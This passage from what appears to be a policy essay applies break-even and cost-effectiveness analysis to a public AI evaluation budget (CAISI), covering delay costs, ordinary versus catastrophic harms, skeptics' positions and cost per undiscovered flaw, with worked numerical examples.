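In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. Either program could pass a break-even test if hijackings were likely and deadly enough. But on these estimates the doors save about 225 times as many lives per dollar, so a government with a limited budget should pay for them first.

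The same comparison matters within CAISI's budget, since basic testing alone would cost $26 million a year. Suppose this basic version would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 60 in a million, and the full version by 80 in a million. (Both figures are made up.)

| | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | $26 million | $60 million | 2.3 |
| Full version | $84 million | $80 million | 0.95 |
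| The extra spending | $58 million | $20 million | 0.34 |

The basic version is clearly worthwhile here, but the extra $58 million is not. If a catastrophe cost $4 trillion instead, both the full version and the extra spending would more than break even, with ratios of 3.8 and about 1.4. But the extra spending would still cost $2.9 million for each one-in-a-million cut in risk. If DNA screening could achieve the same cut for $1 million, the government should expand screening first, whether a catastrophe costs $1 trillion or $4 trillion.

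This comparison requires estimates of how much each program lowers the risk, which break-even analysis was supposed to make unnecessary. But as with the earlier risk models, only the relative sizes of the estimates have to be right.

### The cost of delay

The $84 million leaves out what people lose if testing holds up a useful model. If D is the yearly cost of delays, the threshold becomes

(C + D) / L

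Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces. Delaying it by 30 days, the longest early-access period officials request under the US scheme, would cost about $82 million, nearly as much as CAISI's budget. If all ten releases in a year were 30 days late, the threshold against a $1 trillion disaster would rise from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If only one were late, it would be about 1 in 6,000.

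Much of the cost of delay is avoidable because public evaluators can test a model while the company is still running its own tests. More testers and computing power can also cut four weeks of testing to one. An evaluation budget that is too small could therefore cost the public more in delays than it saves.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds something similar for safety research. In Gan's model, an AI company can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent if it is 75 percent at full speed, and to 14 percent if it is 25 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research.

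The model is a useful counterexample to the idea that a large cut in risk always requires a long delay. However, the added safety leaves customers with less computing power, and the results depend on assumptions about how much risk safety research removes. The model also doesn't cover public testing.

A delay can also give companies time to fix security flaws before criminals get a model that is good at hacking. An analyst should reduce D by the damage this prevents.

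### Counting ordinary harms first

Supporters of an evaluation budget can avoid many of these objections by starting with the harms that are easiest to measure. If B is the yearly value of the ordinary harm that an evaluator prevents, such as fraud and routine hacking, the cut in catastrophic risk has to cover only the remaining cost:

(C − B) / L

In the earlier example of an evaluator that found 20 flaws, each flaw carried $2 million in expected harm, and only a quarter would have stayed hidden without the evaluator. With the same figures, CAISI would cover its $84 million, without counting catastrophes, by finding 168 flaws a year, 42 of which nobody else would have found. If it found half as many, it would cover $42 million, and the threshold against a $1 trillion disaster would fall to 1 in 24,000.

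Jackson argues more broadly for paying attention to medium-sized harms. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with closely connected parts. Jackson expects AI to cause many such accidents, each far smaller than a national catastrophe but together perhaps large enough to cancel much of AI's economic benefit.

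He illustrates this with two countries that compete to benefit from AI. One gets advanced AI first, and the other gets it later but has 5 percent lower accident costs. If the benefits of AI are only slightly larger than the cost of accidents, the second country eventually overtakes the first. For example, if AI brings each country $100 billion a year and accidents cost the first country $98 billion, the first country's net gain is $2 billion. The second country's accidents cost $93.1 billion, so its net gain is $6.9 billion. The dollar figures are invented, and Jackson's 5 percent is only an illustration.

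If ordinary AI accidents and misuse cost the United States $10 billion a year, an $84 million evaluator would pay for itself by preventing 0.84 percent of that harm. Analysts could check such a claim within a few years if companies shared data on incidents. But the same argument supports rival programs. Jackson thinks resilience depends less on how companies develop models than on how people use them and how well society is prepared. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is protected against an AI agent's mistake, a criminal's attack and an ordinary software bug, while a safety test helps only with the first two.

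Starting with ordinary harms could also lead an evaluator to neglect catastrophic ones. A team that has to justify its budget by counting the flaws it gets fixed will look for flaws that are common and easy to count. It would make sense to judge tests for biological weapons separately, since almost all of the value of those tests comes from preventing catastrophes.

### What a skeptic has to reject

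Once the ordinary harms have been counted, the remaining disagreement is about whether evaluation reduces the risk of disaster enough to justify its budget. Assuming no ordinary benefits and no delays, CAISI's full budget of $84 million a year is justified if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster by at least 1 in 12,000, after subtracting the effect of false assurance and anything other testers would have done anyway.

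A skeptic can object that the danger is too small. If the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1 percent, CAISI has to remove only 0.84 percent of the risk to justify its budget. The required share rises to 8.4 percent if the chance is 0.1 percent, and to 84 percent if the chance is 0.01 percent. If the chance is below 0.0084 percent, the budget would not be worthwhile even if CAISI removed the whole risk.

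Skeptics can also accept that the danger is large but doubt that testing reduces it much. In the influenza scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AI added 0.95 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or at least $1 trillion in losses. Someone who accepts that estimate can reject the claim only if they think CAISI would remove less than about 1/113 of the added risk. That is possible, since DNA screening may account for most of the risk reduction.

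The budget can be justified even if testing will probably achieve nothing. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that CAISI has no effect and a 10 percent chance that it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 1,000. The average reduction is 1 in 10,000, which meets the threshold. To reject the budget, a skeptic has to think that the 10 percent or the 1 in 1,000 is too high, or that testing has a comparable chance of raising the risk.

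Supporters have to be just as specific. Someone who defends the budget by saying how terrible human extinction would be has described only the loss. They should also say how likely extinction from AI is in a given year and what share of that risk CAISI would remove.

### Cost per intermediate result

Another option is to measure what a dollar buys at a step before disaster prevention. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, did this in 2023 for courses, workshops, competitions and other programs that train or encourage AI safety researchers. It measured their effect in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research weighted by factors such as the researcher's productivity and the topic's relevance to AI safety. The center estimated how many of these years there would be with and without each program, and divided the difference by the program's cost.

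Suppose a course leads a student to spend two extra years on safety research, and that student is half as productive as a standard researcher and works on a topic with half the standard relevance. The course has produced 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 quality-adjusted research years. If it cost $50,000 per student and one student in ten followed this path, each quality-adjusted year would have cost $1 million.

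For a public evaluator, a natural unit is a serious flaw that nobody else would have found before release. Counting all flaws instead can reverse a comparison between two evaluators:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million | $6 million |
| Flaws found | 20 | 8 |
| Flaws nobody else would have found | 5 | 4 |
| Cost per flaw found | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost per flaw nobody else would have found | $2 million | $1.5 million |

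Evaluator A looks cheaper per finding if we count everything it found, but B adds more per dollar to what would have been found anyway. We can make both comparisons without knowing the probability or cost of a catastrophe, and we could get most of the data from planted flaws.

The unit still has to give more weight to more serious flaws. A jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons might count as 100 minor flaws or as 10,000, and the choice could decide which evaluator ranks higher. Choosing these weights requires some of the judgments about risk that the method seemed to avoid, although experts only have to compare flaws with one another.

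Ranking evaluators this way doesn't show whether any of them is worth funding, but an analyst can test that by applying break-even analysis to a single result. A spends $2 million per flaw that nobody else would have found, so its work breaks even if fixing the average flaw prevents $2 million in expected harm. If the only harm is a $1 trillion disaster, the average fix has to lower the chance of that disaster by 1 in 500,000. A security expert who knows how hard a flaw was to find and what an attacker could do with it has more evidence for estimating that reduction than someone judging a whole agency.
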